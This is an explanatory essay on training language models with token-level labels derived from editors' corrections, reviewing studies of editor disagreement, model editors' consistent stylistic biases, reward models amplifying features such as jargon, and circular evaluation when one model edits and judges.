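When several corrections are valid, labels can record how many editors changed each word. If nine out of ten editors change "the" before "nutshell" and four change "testing", a developer could give the words penalties of 0.9 and 0.4. Training then penalizes the student model more for a widely rejected word than for a debatable one, whereas a single editor's labels might give both the same penalty.

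*QE4PE* labelled a piece of text a minor error if two of three translators changed it, and a major error if all three did. These labels helped to predict what other translators would change. Italian translators who saw no highlights were six times as likely to edit labelled text as unlabelled text. Their Dutch counterparts were about two and a half times as likely.

But the new Italian editors changed only 18% of the characters in the labelled text, and the Dutch editors changed 28%. These figures somewhat understate the editors' agreement with the labels, because a label covers a whole word but an edit may change only its ending. Even so, agreement between two people is much weaker evidence of an error than the word "consensus" suggests.

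Sarti and colleagues counted how many of the six editors had changed each token, then compared these counts with the scores of automatic error detectors. Correlations rose as they included more editors, which suggests that the counts were informative about how debatable an error was. With only one editor's labels, the uncertainty was large enough that choosing a different editor could change the ranking of the best detectors.

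These counts also give more weight to people who edit more. In Sarti and colleagues' study, the heaviest Dutch editor changed nearly five times as many tokens as the lightest, and so contributed nearly five times as many votes for errors. Agreement between editors also doesn't reliably show how serious an error is. The *QE4PE* researchers planted 13 critical errors in the text, such as reversed statements and altered numbers, and the agreement labels did not cover all of them in both languages.

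A count alone also doesn't show whether one group is evenly divided or two groups disagree. If five of ten editors change "have", all ten might be British and split in half, or the five might be all the Americans in a mixed group. To know which readers would object, a developer needs the label to include each editor's background, or at least the dialect each was working in.

### Should developers preserve disagreement?

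Disagreement between editors is worth preserving, partly because a single label discards information that later steps can't recover. If reviewers accept nearly all of each other's corrections, as they did in *ErAConD*, training a student model to avoid the alternatives they accept makes its writing narrower without making it more correct. A developer who keeps separate counts can penalise "have" for American readers but not for British ones, or penalise only the words that almost every editor changes.

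Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) make a related argument in *MuCGEC* about collecting corrections of Chinese text. When annotators submit different but equally acceptable corrections, a senior annotator who must choose one has no good basis for doing so. In their example, a learner wrote the equivalent of "I don't know when he will return back". Removing either of two redundant verbs fixes the sentence, but each choice marks a different word as wrong.

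The case for a single house standard is that it keeps writing consistent, which a mixture of preferences may not. A student model trained on mixed labels could write "the committee have" in one paragraph and "the committee has" in the next, which a careful editor would correct. Annotators can also check their decisions against a written standard, and developers can look up its rule on collective nouns and change it. They can't do that with a reward of −0.31, because the number doesn't show which rule, if any, produced it.

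Editors also disagree because some of them make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined 300 corrections that their reviewers had rejected and found that 57% left an error in place, 32% introduced a new one, and 11% changed the meaning. Counting every editor's decision equally would preserve these mistakes along with the legitimate differences.

Strict guidelines can remove mistakes without forcing annotators to choose between valid corrections. Zhang and colleagues wrote 30 pages of guidelines, assigned three annotators to each sentence and had a senior annotator review the results, and they still kept an average of 2.3 corrections per sentence. When a missing word depended on context the annotators could not see, as in the equivalent of "My dad usually me", they inserted a placeholder instead of guessing the verb.

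Developers could divide the work similarly. A written standard would settle questions on which groups differ, such as which dialect the student should use, and several editors would then correct each draft under that standard. Only words that nearly all the editors changed would receive a penalty. This would require more editing than a single revision per draft, though a developer could start with a sample to find out which kinds of edit are contentious. If the standard called for American English, "have" would still receive a penalty, but the penalty would come from a published rule that British users could see and dispute.

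## Do model editors impose a style of their own?

A written standard can specify whether a student model should write American or British English, but it can't cover the many small decisions an editor makes, such as whether to expand "can't" or add a comma. If an editor model made these decisions at random, they would do little lasting harm. But recent studies of model-edited writing suggest that it makes most of them the same way each time, and that models from different companies tend to make similar choices.

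### Student essays and personal stories

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received an expert's comments and revised their drafts. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. Under an instruction that the paper calls "minimal", the models' revisions had 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the drafts.

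That name is misleading, because the instruction in the paper's appendix is to rewrite the essay at a similar word count, with no mention of limiting the changes. Another instruction, to revise the essay for grammar, is closer to what an editor model receives in training, and it had a much smaller effect when the models did not see the expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far each revision moved a numerical representation of the essay's meaning. For GPT-5 mini, the average shift was 0.24 with the rewriting instruction and 0.05 with the grammar instruction, and for Gemini it was 0.35 and 0.04. The figures for adjectives and pronouns therefore describe free rewriting rather than minimal editing.

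The human baseline is also limited because the students were revising their own essays. A professional editor working on someone else's essay might have changed more.

To test newer models, van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, took 300 personal stories from an existing collection that included Reddit posts and transcripts of oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each story under three instructions: to improve it, to rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. The study tracked 13 markers of style. With the first two instructions, all 13 moved in the same direction for all three models. These are some of the average changes when the instruction was to improve the story:

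| Marker | Change |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Vocabulary diversity | +53% |
| Word length | +8.5% |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8.4% |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% |
| Contractions | −31% |

Measured against the normal variation between texts, Gemini's edits had more than twice the average effect of GPT-5.4's, with Claude's in between.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32%. It reversed only two markers, and only for GPT-5.4 and Claude, whose rewrites had slightly more contractions and shorter sentences than the originals. The instruction limited additions better than it prevented removals. It cut the effects on word length and emotional vocabulary by about 55%, but the effects on first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. The remaining removals are a problem for edit-derived labels, which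 mark removed words as bad. Some additions also remained. In a plain account of messaging a stranger, Claude inserted the sentence "Something inside me shifted."

When the models rewrote 50 of the stories three times, most markers came out much the same each time. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, barely altered the pattern. Voting among one model's attempts, which the previous section described, would therefore keep many of these changes.

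But van Nuenen did not compare the models with human editors, and a copy-editor might also replace "gonna" or expand "can't". The study is good evidence that models edit in a consistent direction, but weaker evidence that this direction is unique to models.

### Why consistent edits add up

Suppose 100 drafts contain "I can't" and another 100 contain "I cannot", and all of them are acceptable. One editor switches each form to the other 30% of the time, at random. Another changes "can't" to "cannot" 30% of the time and never does the reverse. If each form is a single token, *TLCR*'s rewards (the share of cases where the editor inserted the token, minus the share where it removed it) are:

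| Editor | Needless edits | Reward for "can't" | Reward for "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches both ways | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Only expands "can't" | 30 | −0.18 | +0.13 |

The random editor makes twice as many needless edits, but they cancel out. The consistent editor's edits become a reward for the formal style.

Random edits cancel out only when equal numbers go each way. If the student writes "can't" in 900 drafts and "cannot" in 100, random switching gives "can't" a reward of −0.15 and "cannot" +0.55, because far more edits turn "can't" into "cannot" than the reverse. Training then pushes the student towards a more even mixture. If developers keep collecting fresh drafts, this pressure fades as the two forms become equally common. With the consistent editor, the reward for "can't" stays at −0.18 however rarely the student writes it, so the student could eventually stop using it.

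More drafts would not remove the consistent editor's bias. Adding other editor models would help only if their biases differed, but the three that van Nuenen tested all moved every marker in the same direction when asked to improve or rewrite a story.

An editor also has many more chances to change style than to correct errors. The average story went from about 8 commas to 13. If each added comma earned a reward of 0.2, the five extra commas would offset the −1 for a wrong number.

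A reward model can also generalise from these edits. An editor that changes "can't" to "cannot", "gonna" to "going to" and "help" to "assistance" makes the text more formal each time. A reward model trained on enough such edits could learn to reward formality itself, and would then penalise informal words that no editor had changed.

### How a reward model can exaggerate a preference

Even a slight regularity in the training data can become a strong preference. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied how reward models and judge models respond to length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used GPT-4o to create pairs of responses that differed mainly in one of these features. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair.

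All four reward models in the study were trained on the same public collection of preferences. In a sample of that collection, when only one of two responses contained jargon, the response with jargon was preferred only 54.4% of the time. But when the researchers isolated jargon in their own pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Across all five features, they disagreed in 39.4% of cases. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

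A small imbalance can grow under the usual preference formula. If jargon wins 54.4% of comparisons and the responses don't differ in any other way, a reward model that fits the data perfectly gives the response with jargon a lead of log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18 points. Even this small lead makes the reward model rank the response with jargon first in every such pair.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the student for this lead. It usually includes a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original student. Training that best balances reward and penalty multiplies the odds of choosing jargon over an equally good plain response by e^(0.18/β), or about six when β is 0.1. A student that used to choose jargon half the time would then choose it about 85% of the time.

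An editor model's revisions could produce a much larger imbalance than 54.4%, because methods such as Xu and colleagues' treat every revision as better than its draft. Suppose revisions are more formal than their drafts in 90% of pairs and less formal in the rest. If nothing else explained the wins, formality alone would give a response a lead of log 9, or about 2.2 points. This extrapolates from Bharadwaj and colleagues' work, which studied preferences between whole responses, not edits.

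Reward models can strongly prefer a feature without being wrong. They chose responses with list formatting 89.5% of the time, but people liked those responses too, and the models' choices differed from people's in only about 15% of those pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% by adding training pairs in which the losing response had an exaggerated feature, such as extra jargon. The added pairs helped most with vagueness and jargon, but slightly increased disagreement about lists and flattery. Developers who train on edits could similarly add pairs in which a version that differs only in style does not win.

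### When a model wrote the draft

The two studies of model revisions used human writing, but in training the draft usually comes from the student model. That draft may already have the long words and extra commas that an editor would add. In van Nuenen's study, contractions fell most in transcripts of speech, less in Reddit posts, and hardly at all in written recollections that were already fairly formal. An editor might change a model's draft even less.

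*A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes detecting machine-written text by asking a model to rewrite a passage and counting the edits, since models tend to change model-written text less than human text. It also hypothesizes that a model will change its own writing least. If so, an editor closely related to the student would mark fewer of the student's stylistic choices as errors.

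An editor model would leave alone any faults it shares with the model it edits. Professional writers interviewed for *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) reported that model-written text needed more editing than human writing, largely because of clichés, odd metaphors and needlessly complex vocabulary. An editor model that leaves a cliché in place gives those words a neutral label, or a positive one if the training rule rewards untouched text, so it can reinforce a style even where it makes no edits.

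Human editors miss some of these features too. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit model-written drafts of texts such as wedding vows and apology letters until the drafts matched their own style. People replaced "assistance" with "help", removed dashes and switched to British conventions. Their edits moved the drafts towards their own writing, as measured by a model that compares styles, but the edited texts remained closer to model-written text than to what the same people wrote unaided. The edited texts also varied less from person to person than their unaided writing did.

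The participants rated the edited texts as no less representative of their style than their unaided writing. They may not have noticed the model's remaining style, or the style measure may have detected features they didn't care about. The measure may also have understated how much of the model's style they had removed, because each person's unaided samples came from different writing tasks. Still, the result suggests that asking people to approve an editor model's revisions would not reliably remove the model's style.

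Some model editors write very differently from the student. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) trained small open models to carry out tasks in a web browser. Before each action, the student wrote its reasoning, a plan and notes. It had already learned to imitate successful runs by GPT-5.5, which then served as the editor, finding the first mistake in each failed run and rewriting the student's steps from there on.

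Even after the earlier imitation, the student assigned these corrections low probability. Their perplexity was several times that of the student's own steps, and up to about ten times as high in the reasoning, while the corrected actions were much closer to what the student would have written. Ordinary imitation would therefore have mostly taught the student the editor's wording, since the actions that fixed the failures accounted for only a few percent of the training loss.

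Ishmam and Marino then gave GPT-5.5 examples of the student's writing and asked for corrections in that style. The share of tasks that a four-billion-parameter student completed rose from 33.0% to 41.1%. Perplexity can't fully separate style from new content, and these edits were not minimal, since they rewrote whole steps. But the result shows that an editor's style can make its corrections less effective even when a model wrote the draft.

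The size of the difference will depend on the editor. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B polished the same human texts under instructions that ranged from light to heavy editing. GPT-4o changed about two and a half times as much as Llama at the lightest level, but Llama changed more at the heaviest. A developer therefore can't assume that an editor that makes few changes under one instruction will make few under another.

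### Does the student inherit the editor's style?

The most direct test would be to have different editors revise the same drafts, train one student on each editor's labels, and compare how the students write. No published experiment appears to have done this, but several come close.

Ishmam and Marino compared three editors, giving each the same instructions and examples of the student's style. The student completed 41.1% of web tasks when GPT-5.5 was the editor, 33.3% with Claude Opus 5 and 26.9% with Qwen-3.8 27B. The choice of editor clearly affected task completion, but these scores don't measure style.

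*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested different models for scoring each token of a student model's programming solutions. When the scorer was a further-trained copy of the student, the student's reasoning stayed about the same length. When the scorer was either of two less closely related models, the student's reasoning collapsed to about 1,500 tokens within six updates, and its word choices became more predictable. Changing the scorer changed how the student wrote, at least in length and variety.

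*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) measured style more directly. In its experiment, a student model learned from the scores that a smaller teacher model gave to the student's tokens. The researchers compared the student's answers to competition mathematics problems with those of the teacher and of a similar student trained by reinforcement learning. The comparison covered five categories of style, including how often each model used connectives, negations and pronouns. In all five, the first student was closer to the other student after 30 updates but closer to the teacher after 150.

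This is the best available evidence that scores on a student's own words can transmit another model's style. Labels derived from edits also apply to the student's own words, but they usually take only three values and so carry less information than scores, which could make their effect weaker. The effect could be stronger if the training rule rewards the words the editor inserted, because the student then learns directly from the editor's writing.

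Students trained to imitate whole responses readily pick up their teachers' style. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts wrote reasoning and answers about as long as their teachers'. The strongest teacher produced the weakest student, so the students did not simply copy whatever made a teacher good at the task.

An inherited style can also survive further training. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, examined 12 public models descended from students that had imitated DeepSeek-R1. Developers had since trained ten of them further without new R1 responses. The researchers correctly identified R1 as the source for all 12 by comparing sequences of parts of speech. If edits transmit style in the same way, developers can't count on later training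 to remove it.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Developers could train students on labels from at least two editors, train a control group on random needless edits, and use van Nuenen's markers to compare each student's writing before and after training. If each student's style moved towards its own editor's, the labels would be passing on style. If all the students changed in the same way, the cause could be a style that the editors share or something else in the training, and the control group would help to show which.

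### When people prefer the edited text

An editor's style may be an improvement. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs about political issues. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version from the writer's numerical rating of the issue, bullet points or full paragraph. The writers could edit this version before choosing between it and their own. They preferred the model's version in 63% of cases, and in more than half even when the model had only reworked their full paragraph.

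Readers who did not know how the paragraphs had been written also rated the model versions higher, by 9.5 points out of 100 for clarity and 23.4 for informativeness. Because the raters were human, these scores avoid the bias of judge models towards related models. They also fit the earlier finding that many of GPT-4o's grammar corrections were at least as good as the human ones. A developer could reasonably want a student model to learn from such edits.

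But the same versions made writers' opinions seem more extreme, which most writers did not want. The effects on readers' impressions were about half as large when the model reworked a full paragraph as when it had only a rating, but all three models still tended to shift those impressions in the same direction. Warning writers about the changes did not reliably change which version they chose.

In a follow-up study, where the models worked from bullet points, Röttger and colleagues tried to remove the unwanted effect. An instruction to preserve the writer's position made no clear difference. Generating several versions and using reward models to choose the one closest to the writer's position worked better, cutting the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But it also made the writers seem less clear and confident, and they preferred the model's version in 48.8% of cases, down from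 58.9%.

The qualities people liked were therefore hard to separate from the ones they didn't, and edit-derived labels have the same problem. If an editor adds a useful example, three commas and a more confident tone, readers may like the result because of the example, but a program that compares the two versions will label every addition as positive.

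## Which human judgements reach the editor?

When an editor model changes "have" to "has", usually nobody has looked at the sentence, but several groups of people have influenced the edit. Annotators shaped the way the editor writes by comparing responses during its training. The company that built the editor hired those annotators, wrote their guidelines and decided how much their choices would count. The researchers who run the student's training wrote the instruction that came with the draft. In some methods, the editor also receives a person's judgement of the draft or of another response to the same prompt, and that person is the only one of all these people who has read anything connected with the text.

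### What editors see and what they still decide

Editors receive very different things along with the draft:

| Method | What the editor receives | What the editor still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A request for a more helpful response | What is unhelpful about the draft |
| *TLCR* | The response that people preferred | Which differences explain the preference |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Three criteria: clarity, correctness and engagement | What each one requires in this draft |
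| Constitutional AI | A written principle | Whether the draft breaks it, and how to fix that |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | A notice that the answer is wrong | Where the mistake is |

In Xu and colleagues' method, people had compared two responses, but Claude-2 was given only the one they liked less. Their choice determined which response Claude-2 edited but did not influence which parts of it Claude-2 changed. Suppose people rejected a response because it gave the wrong date for a meeting. Claude-2 could leave the date alone and change "have" to "has", and the training program would still treat the revision as better than the original.

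*TLCR* also shows GPT-4 the response that people chose, but not why they chose it. As D'Oosterlinck and colleagues point out, two responses can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the preference. If the chosen response has the right date and also happens to contain "the committee has", GPT-4 may copy both into the draft, replacing "have" with "has". The penalty on "have" would then look like a human preference, although the people who compared the responses may never have noticed the verb.

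In CLAIR, the method from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, no person judged the drafts. The prompt told GPT4-turbo to act as a teacher, make a student's answer "clearer, more correct, and more engaging", and copy the parts that needed no correction. In one example, the draft miscounted the Parisian restaurants in a short table, and GPT4-turbo changed the count from two to three. It also added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which the table does not mention. Correcting the count involved little taste, because anyone can count the restaurants, but GPT4-turbo had to decide what readers would find engaging. The researchers then discarded revisions that changed an answer's length too much, so their judgement also affected which edits reached the student.

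In Constitutional AI, the editor worked from 16 written principles about avoiding harm. The model answered a provocative request, criticised its answer under a randomly chosen principle and rewrote it, then repeated the process with other principles. Annotators also influenced the edits, because Anthropic had already trained this model on human preferences for helpfulness. People can dispute a written principle, as they can a house standard. But the model still has to decide what counts as harmful, and a principle about harm doesn't cover whether "committee" takes "has" or "have". If the model changes "have" while removing something dangerous, that change comes from its own habits.

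### Checking against a correct solution

A correct solution constrains an editor more tightly than a general principle does. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a reference solution to a mathematics problem along with the model's own failed attempt. People wrote many of the reference solutions, and Google's Gemini wrote some of the others. The researchers prompted the model to check each step, find the first serious error that the attempt never recovers from, and write one replacement step without giving away the answer.

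The researchers tested these replacements on 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 of its earlier attempts. They had the model continue 32 times from each starting point:

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Correct continuations |
|---|---|---|
| The original faulty step | 29 | 0.07% |
| A replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| A replacement written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |
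| A larger model's replacement, also written with the reference solution | 101 | 2.87% |

In this test, showing the editor the reference solution helped more than switching to a larger editor. The solution made correct continuations about nine times as common, while the larger editor less than doubled their frequency.

The reference solution can help an editor reject a false claim even when the editor's own reasoning is confused. In one sample, the attempt claimed that a sequence with finitely many distinct blocks of 2,025 terms must eventually repeat. The editor correctly rejected this, but added that the claim would hold if the sequence used only finitely many values. It then cited counterexamples from the reference solution that used only finitely many values.

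Yang, Bai and colleagues then trained the student to imitate the correct part of each attempt followed by the replacement step, and finished with ordinary reinforcement learning. On 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a collection of olympiad-level questions, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 25.6%, compared with 23.5% for reinforcement learning alone. The average score on four sets of competition problems was 25.1 before training, 32.0 after reinforcement learning alone and 34.9 with the edits as well. The average fell to 21.2 when the student instead began by imitating the reference solutions, so the solutions were more useful for checking the student's work than as text to copy.

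A reference solution can be used to check the mathematics but not the wording. The student also learns to imitate everything it wrote before the error, so an odd phrase there becomes more likely even though nobody has approved it.

### Following a critique

Open-ended writing has no reference solution, but a critique can state what is wrong with it. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave editors a pair of responses and a critique, and told them to return one corrected response. The editor could replace a fact that the critique identified as wrong, but had to leave unchanged anything the critique did not say to change. The prompt included the instructions "Do not fix other errors. Do not improve style." The word "have" would therefore stay unless the critique identified it as a problem.

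The critiques came from a model, however, and people influenced them only indirectly. People had written critiques of 12,000 pairs of responses. Qwen3.7-Max, a model from Alibaba, turned these into checklists of points that a good critique should cover. Another model learned to write such checklists for new pairs, including 48,000 for which the training data recorded only a preference. A verifier model then compared the critic's remarks with each checklist. If the critic covered m points correctly, missed u and got e wrong, its score was:

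2m / (2m + u + 2e)

With two points covered, one missed and one wrong, the score is 4/7, or about 0.57. A critic that chose the right response earned a reward of 1 plus half this score, or about 1.29 here. A critic that chose the wrong response earned nothing for its remarks.

The extra reward brought the critic closer to people's reasons. When Li and colleagues included it, 17% of the critic's correct choices rested on arguments that had little in common with the human critique, compared with 26% without it. But when they broke the critiques into individual claims and used GPT-5.5 as the judge, the full method's agreement with people was an F1 score of only 19 out of 100. Some of the unmatched claims may be good ones that no person made. Still, an editor that follows such a critique is mostly acting on the critic's own points rather than people's.

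Critiques from this method led to larger improvements than those from rival critics in mathematics, programming and general questions. The measured improvement also reflected the critic's choice among eight candidate answers, so it does not isolate the effect of editing. Li and colleagues used the edits only to evaluate critiques, not for training. Developers who wanted labels from such edits could not treat unchanged words as approved, because the editor was instructed to ignore any error the critique did not mention.

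### Edits by professional writers

Developers can also pay people to do the editing. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* recruited 18 writers, aged 26 to 35, through the mailing lists of graduate creative writing programmes. They made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 for a collection called LAMP. Five of the writers edited 57% of the paragraphs.

Each edit had to be assigned to a category, such as cliché, purple prose or awkward wording. The researchers had built these categories from the comments of eight writers in a pilot study, keeping only those that at least four had raised. One writer disliked phrases such as "seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do, calling them "not technically wrong" but inelegant. Writing teachers had told this writer to avoid them. If a developer trained a model on such edits, the model would be penalised for using "seemed"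 because of those teachers' advice.

Human edits can also be a poor source of token labels. About 30% of the edits that were not deletions changed the meaning. In one story, a writer replaced a vague phrase about "unsaid words" with the new fact that a woman had not told the others her boyfriend was black. The change may improve the story, but giving the new words positive labels would reward a detail that belongs only in that story.

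Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used an expanded version of LAMP to train reward models. The models learned to tell an edited paragraph from its draft and to predict the scores that writers had given each version. The best one chose the better text in 74.3% of cases, averaged over five collections of writing comparisons. GPT-4o, with no examples, managed 40.9%, which is worse than guessing. But the gap depended on whose judgements the two were predicting:

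| | Expert-judged pairs from LAMP | Crowd-judged pairs from LM Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 55.4% |
| Reward model trained on writers' edits | 72.6% | 51.0% |

LM Arena collects votes from the general public. These votes may be noisier, and no model in the comparison reached 60% on them. Even so, the reward model had learned the preferences of a particular group, and those preferences barely helped it predict the public's choices.

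Chakrabarty and colleagues also trained editor models on the writers' edits. For each draft, they generated 20 revisions and used the reward model to select the best. Nine professional writers then ranked three versions. The average rank was 1.58 for the selected revision, 2.09 for a random revision and 2.26 for the draft, where 1 is best. The writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time. These nine writers also came from leading creative writing programmes, so the result shows that the reward model had learned tastes shared by other writers with similar training.

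The researchers also added their own judgements. For a later version of the reward model, they scored every paragraph by an award-winning author at 10 and every published paragraph by a graduate student at 7.5. Prize juries and magazine editors also influenced the reward through those scores.

### Edits by the people who use the text

Users who correct a model's draft for their own purposes provide more direct evidence, because they know what they wanted to write. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a model compare its draft with the user's version and write a short description of what the user seemed to prefer. The program added that description to the prompt for similar tasks, without training the model further. A user could read a description such as "prefers British usage" and correct it. But in the main experiments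 GPT-4 simulated the users, with preferences that the researchers had written, so the experiments tested whether the method could recover preferences already put into words.

Real users' edits are harder to interpret. Changing "has" back to "have" is a clear choice, but a user who leaves "has" in place may not have noticed it. Baumler and colleagues' participants left much of the model's style in place. Users also edit because they have changed their minds or have information the model lacked. If a developer treats those edits as corrections, training makes the student less likely to produce words that were reasonable when it wrote them.

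### Inherited judgement or filtered judgement?

The case for model editors is that companies have already trained them on a great deal of human judgement, which they can apply to any number of drafts. LAMP's writers earned $100 for every 25 paragraphs, so 100,000 paragraphs would have cost $400,000. The writers also scored drafts inconsistently. On a scale from 1 to 10, one writer's median score was 7 and another's was 2. A single model working under one instruction avoids much of that variation. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* also found that professional writers preferred model-edited text to unedited text, though they liked other writers' edits best.

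The objection is that a model passes on an average of many people's preferences, shaped by its developer's choices about whom to ask, what to ask them and how to use the answers. The labels may not reflect even an average, because if the editor always picks the more popular verb, the annotators who preferred the other one have no effect on them. GPT-4o disagreed with LAMP's experts more often than it agreed with them, which also suggests that broad training does not guarantee agreement with a particular group.

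Human editors are also a selected group, as the table of LAMP and LM Arena results shows. But the LAMP researchers published each writer's age, profession and training, so a developer can see whose taste the edits represent and hire different people. Developers rarely publish comparable details about the annotators behind a commercial model. This omission matters much more when the editor changes tone or dialect, where the choice of annotators may decide the label, than when it corrects a sum, which almost everyone would accept.

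### An experiment to separate the sources

Researchers could measure these influences by having the same drafts edited repeatedly, varying the editor, the instruction and the supplied judgement independently. For each combination, they would record which words in the draft were labelled bad. They would also run every combination twice to find out how many labels change by chance alone.

Suppose the drafts all contain "The committee have decided to meet on 3 May", and the date is wrong. The experiment uses two editors, two instructions, and either no critique or a person's critique that mentions only the date. The share of drafts in which "have" receives a bad label might be:

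| Instruction | Critique | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the errors | None | 80% | 70% |
| Correct the errors | The date is wrong | 20% | 10% |
| Keep British usage | None | 10% | 10% |
| Keep British usage | The date is wrong | 0% | 0% |

Averaged over the other conditions, changing the editor moves the share by 5 percentage points, supplying the critique moves it by 35, and changing the instruction moves it by 40. But the full set of combinations shows that the critique's effect depends on the instruction. The critique lowers the share by 60 points under the general instruction but by only 10 when the editor is already told to keep British usage.

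The task must stay the same throughout. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also asked GPT4-turbo to choose between two of the student's own answers by the same three criteria it had used for revising. The best student trained on those choices scored 46.1% on MixEval-Hard, compared with 49.1% for the best student trained on revisions.

To test whether the editor uses the supplied judgement at all, researchers could also give it a critique of a different draft, or tell it that people preferred the response they in fact rejected. If the labels stay much the same, the human judgement has little influence. *InT* comes closest to such an experiment, since it varied both the reference solution and the size of the editor. But it did not try the larger editor without the solution, and it counted solved problems instead of changes in labels.

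A small difference between editors would not prove that the labels are free of the editors' preferences. Editors A and B may both favour "has" because both companies hired mostly American annotators. To detect a shared preference like this, researchers could train two copies of one open model, one on British annotators' preferences and the other on American annotators', and use both as editors. Any consistent difference in the labels would then come from the annotators, because the developer, the instruction and the drafts would be the same. Training the two copies would be the expensive part of the experiment. The rest needs only a few thousand revisions, and researchers could take the human critiques from the collection that Li and colleagues used.

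## When is AI-labelled reward checked only against itself?

A reward model that has learned an editor model's habits will do well on any test labelled by the same editor. Suppose the editor always changes "The committee have decided" to "The committee has decided", and the reward model learns to penalise "have". If developers test the reward model on new drafts revised by the same editor, the penalty will match the editor's label every time. If they then use the editor to compare the student model's writing before and after training, it may well choose the version with "has". Both results would look like success, although no British readers, who might accept "have", had checked the sentences.

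This circularity takes three forms:

- Developers test a reward model on labels from the editor that trained it.
- Developers ask the editor, or a model related to it, to judge the finished student.
- One model writes the drafts, edits them and supplies the reward.

### Testing a reward model on its editor's labels

The discriminator in *TLCR* predicted token labels with 81.4% accuracy on test data labelled by GPT-4's edits. *TLCR* treats this as evidence of alignment with human preferences, and explains that token labels from people are hard to obtain. The test does show that the discriminator had learned something general about how GPT-4 edits, rather than only memorising its training drafts. But nobody had checked GPT-4's labels on individual tokens.

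The figure also needs a baseline. If the test included neutral tokens and GPT-4 had changed 20% of the tokens, a program that labelled every token neutral would be right 80% of the time. *TLCR* does not break the accuracy down by label.

Agreement with an editor is also weak evidence of agreement with people unless the editor's accuracy is known. Suppose every label is either good or bad, and people would accept 70% of GPT-4's labels. A discriminator that matches 81.4% of those labels could agree with people on anywhere from 51% to 89% of tokens, depending on whether it differs from GPT-4 on the labels GPT-4 got right or the ones it got wrong. In the translation research described earlier, a model trained on labels derived from edits was much better at predicting edits than at finding the errors that experts marked.

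*TLCR* also ran a more independent test, scoring the finished students with an ordinary reward model trained on people's choices between whole responses. The student trained on token rewards scored 4.13, almost as high as the 4.28 of a student trained to maximise that score. So the token rewards had moved the student towards the kind of response people chose.

Xu and colleagues' test is harder to interpret. Their reward model, trained on Claude-2's edits, gave the better response a higher score in 85.2% of cases, compared with 58.2% for one trained on the original preferences. But they call the test data only "the evaluation set" and do not say who or what decided which response was better. If the test pairs were drafts and Claude-2's revisions of them, the 85.2% measures how often the reward model scored Claude-2's revision above the draft.

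*AlpacaFarm* (2023), the source of their data, introduced a simulation environment in which language models stand in for human annotators. It found that a single choice by the simulated annotators used for training matched the majority of three others only 57% of the time, compared with 65% for people. By a rough calculation, even a perfect predictor of the more popular response could match at most about 66% of single choices by the simulated annotators and 73% of those by people. An accuracy of 85.2% is too high for either, so the test labels probably came from a more consistent source, and Claude-2's edits are an obvious candidate.

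### When the editor also judges the student

GPT-4 supplied the edits for *TLCR* and also judged both of its benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational tasks, it scored the students' answers from 1 to 10:

| Training after the initial imitation stage | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.90 |
| GPT-4's revisions, whole-response reward | 4.21 |
| Original human preferences, whole-response reward | 4.68 |
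| GPT-4's revisions, fixed token rewards | 4.89 |
| GPT-4's revisions, continuous token rewards | 5.04 |

The second row is a useful control because its student also learned from GPT-4's revisions, yet scored almost half a point lower than the one trained on human preferences. Exposure to GPT-4's text therefore can't by itself explain the 5.04. Token rewards could still have trained the student to match GPT-4's preferences more efficiently, since a better training method should pass on stylistic habits as well as corrections.

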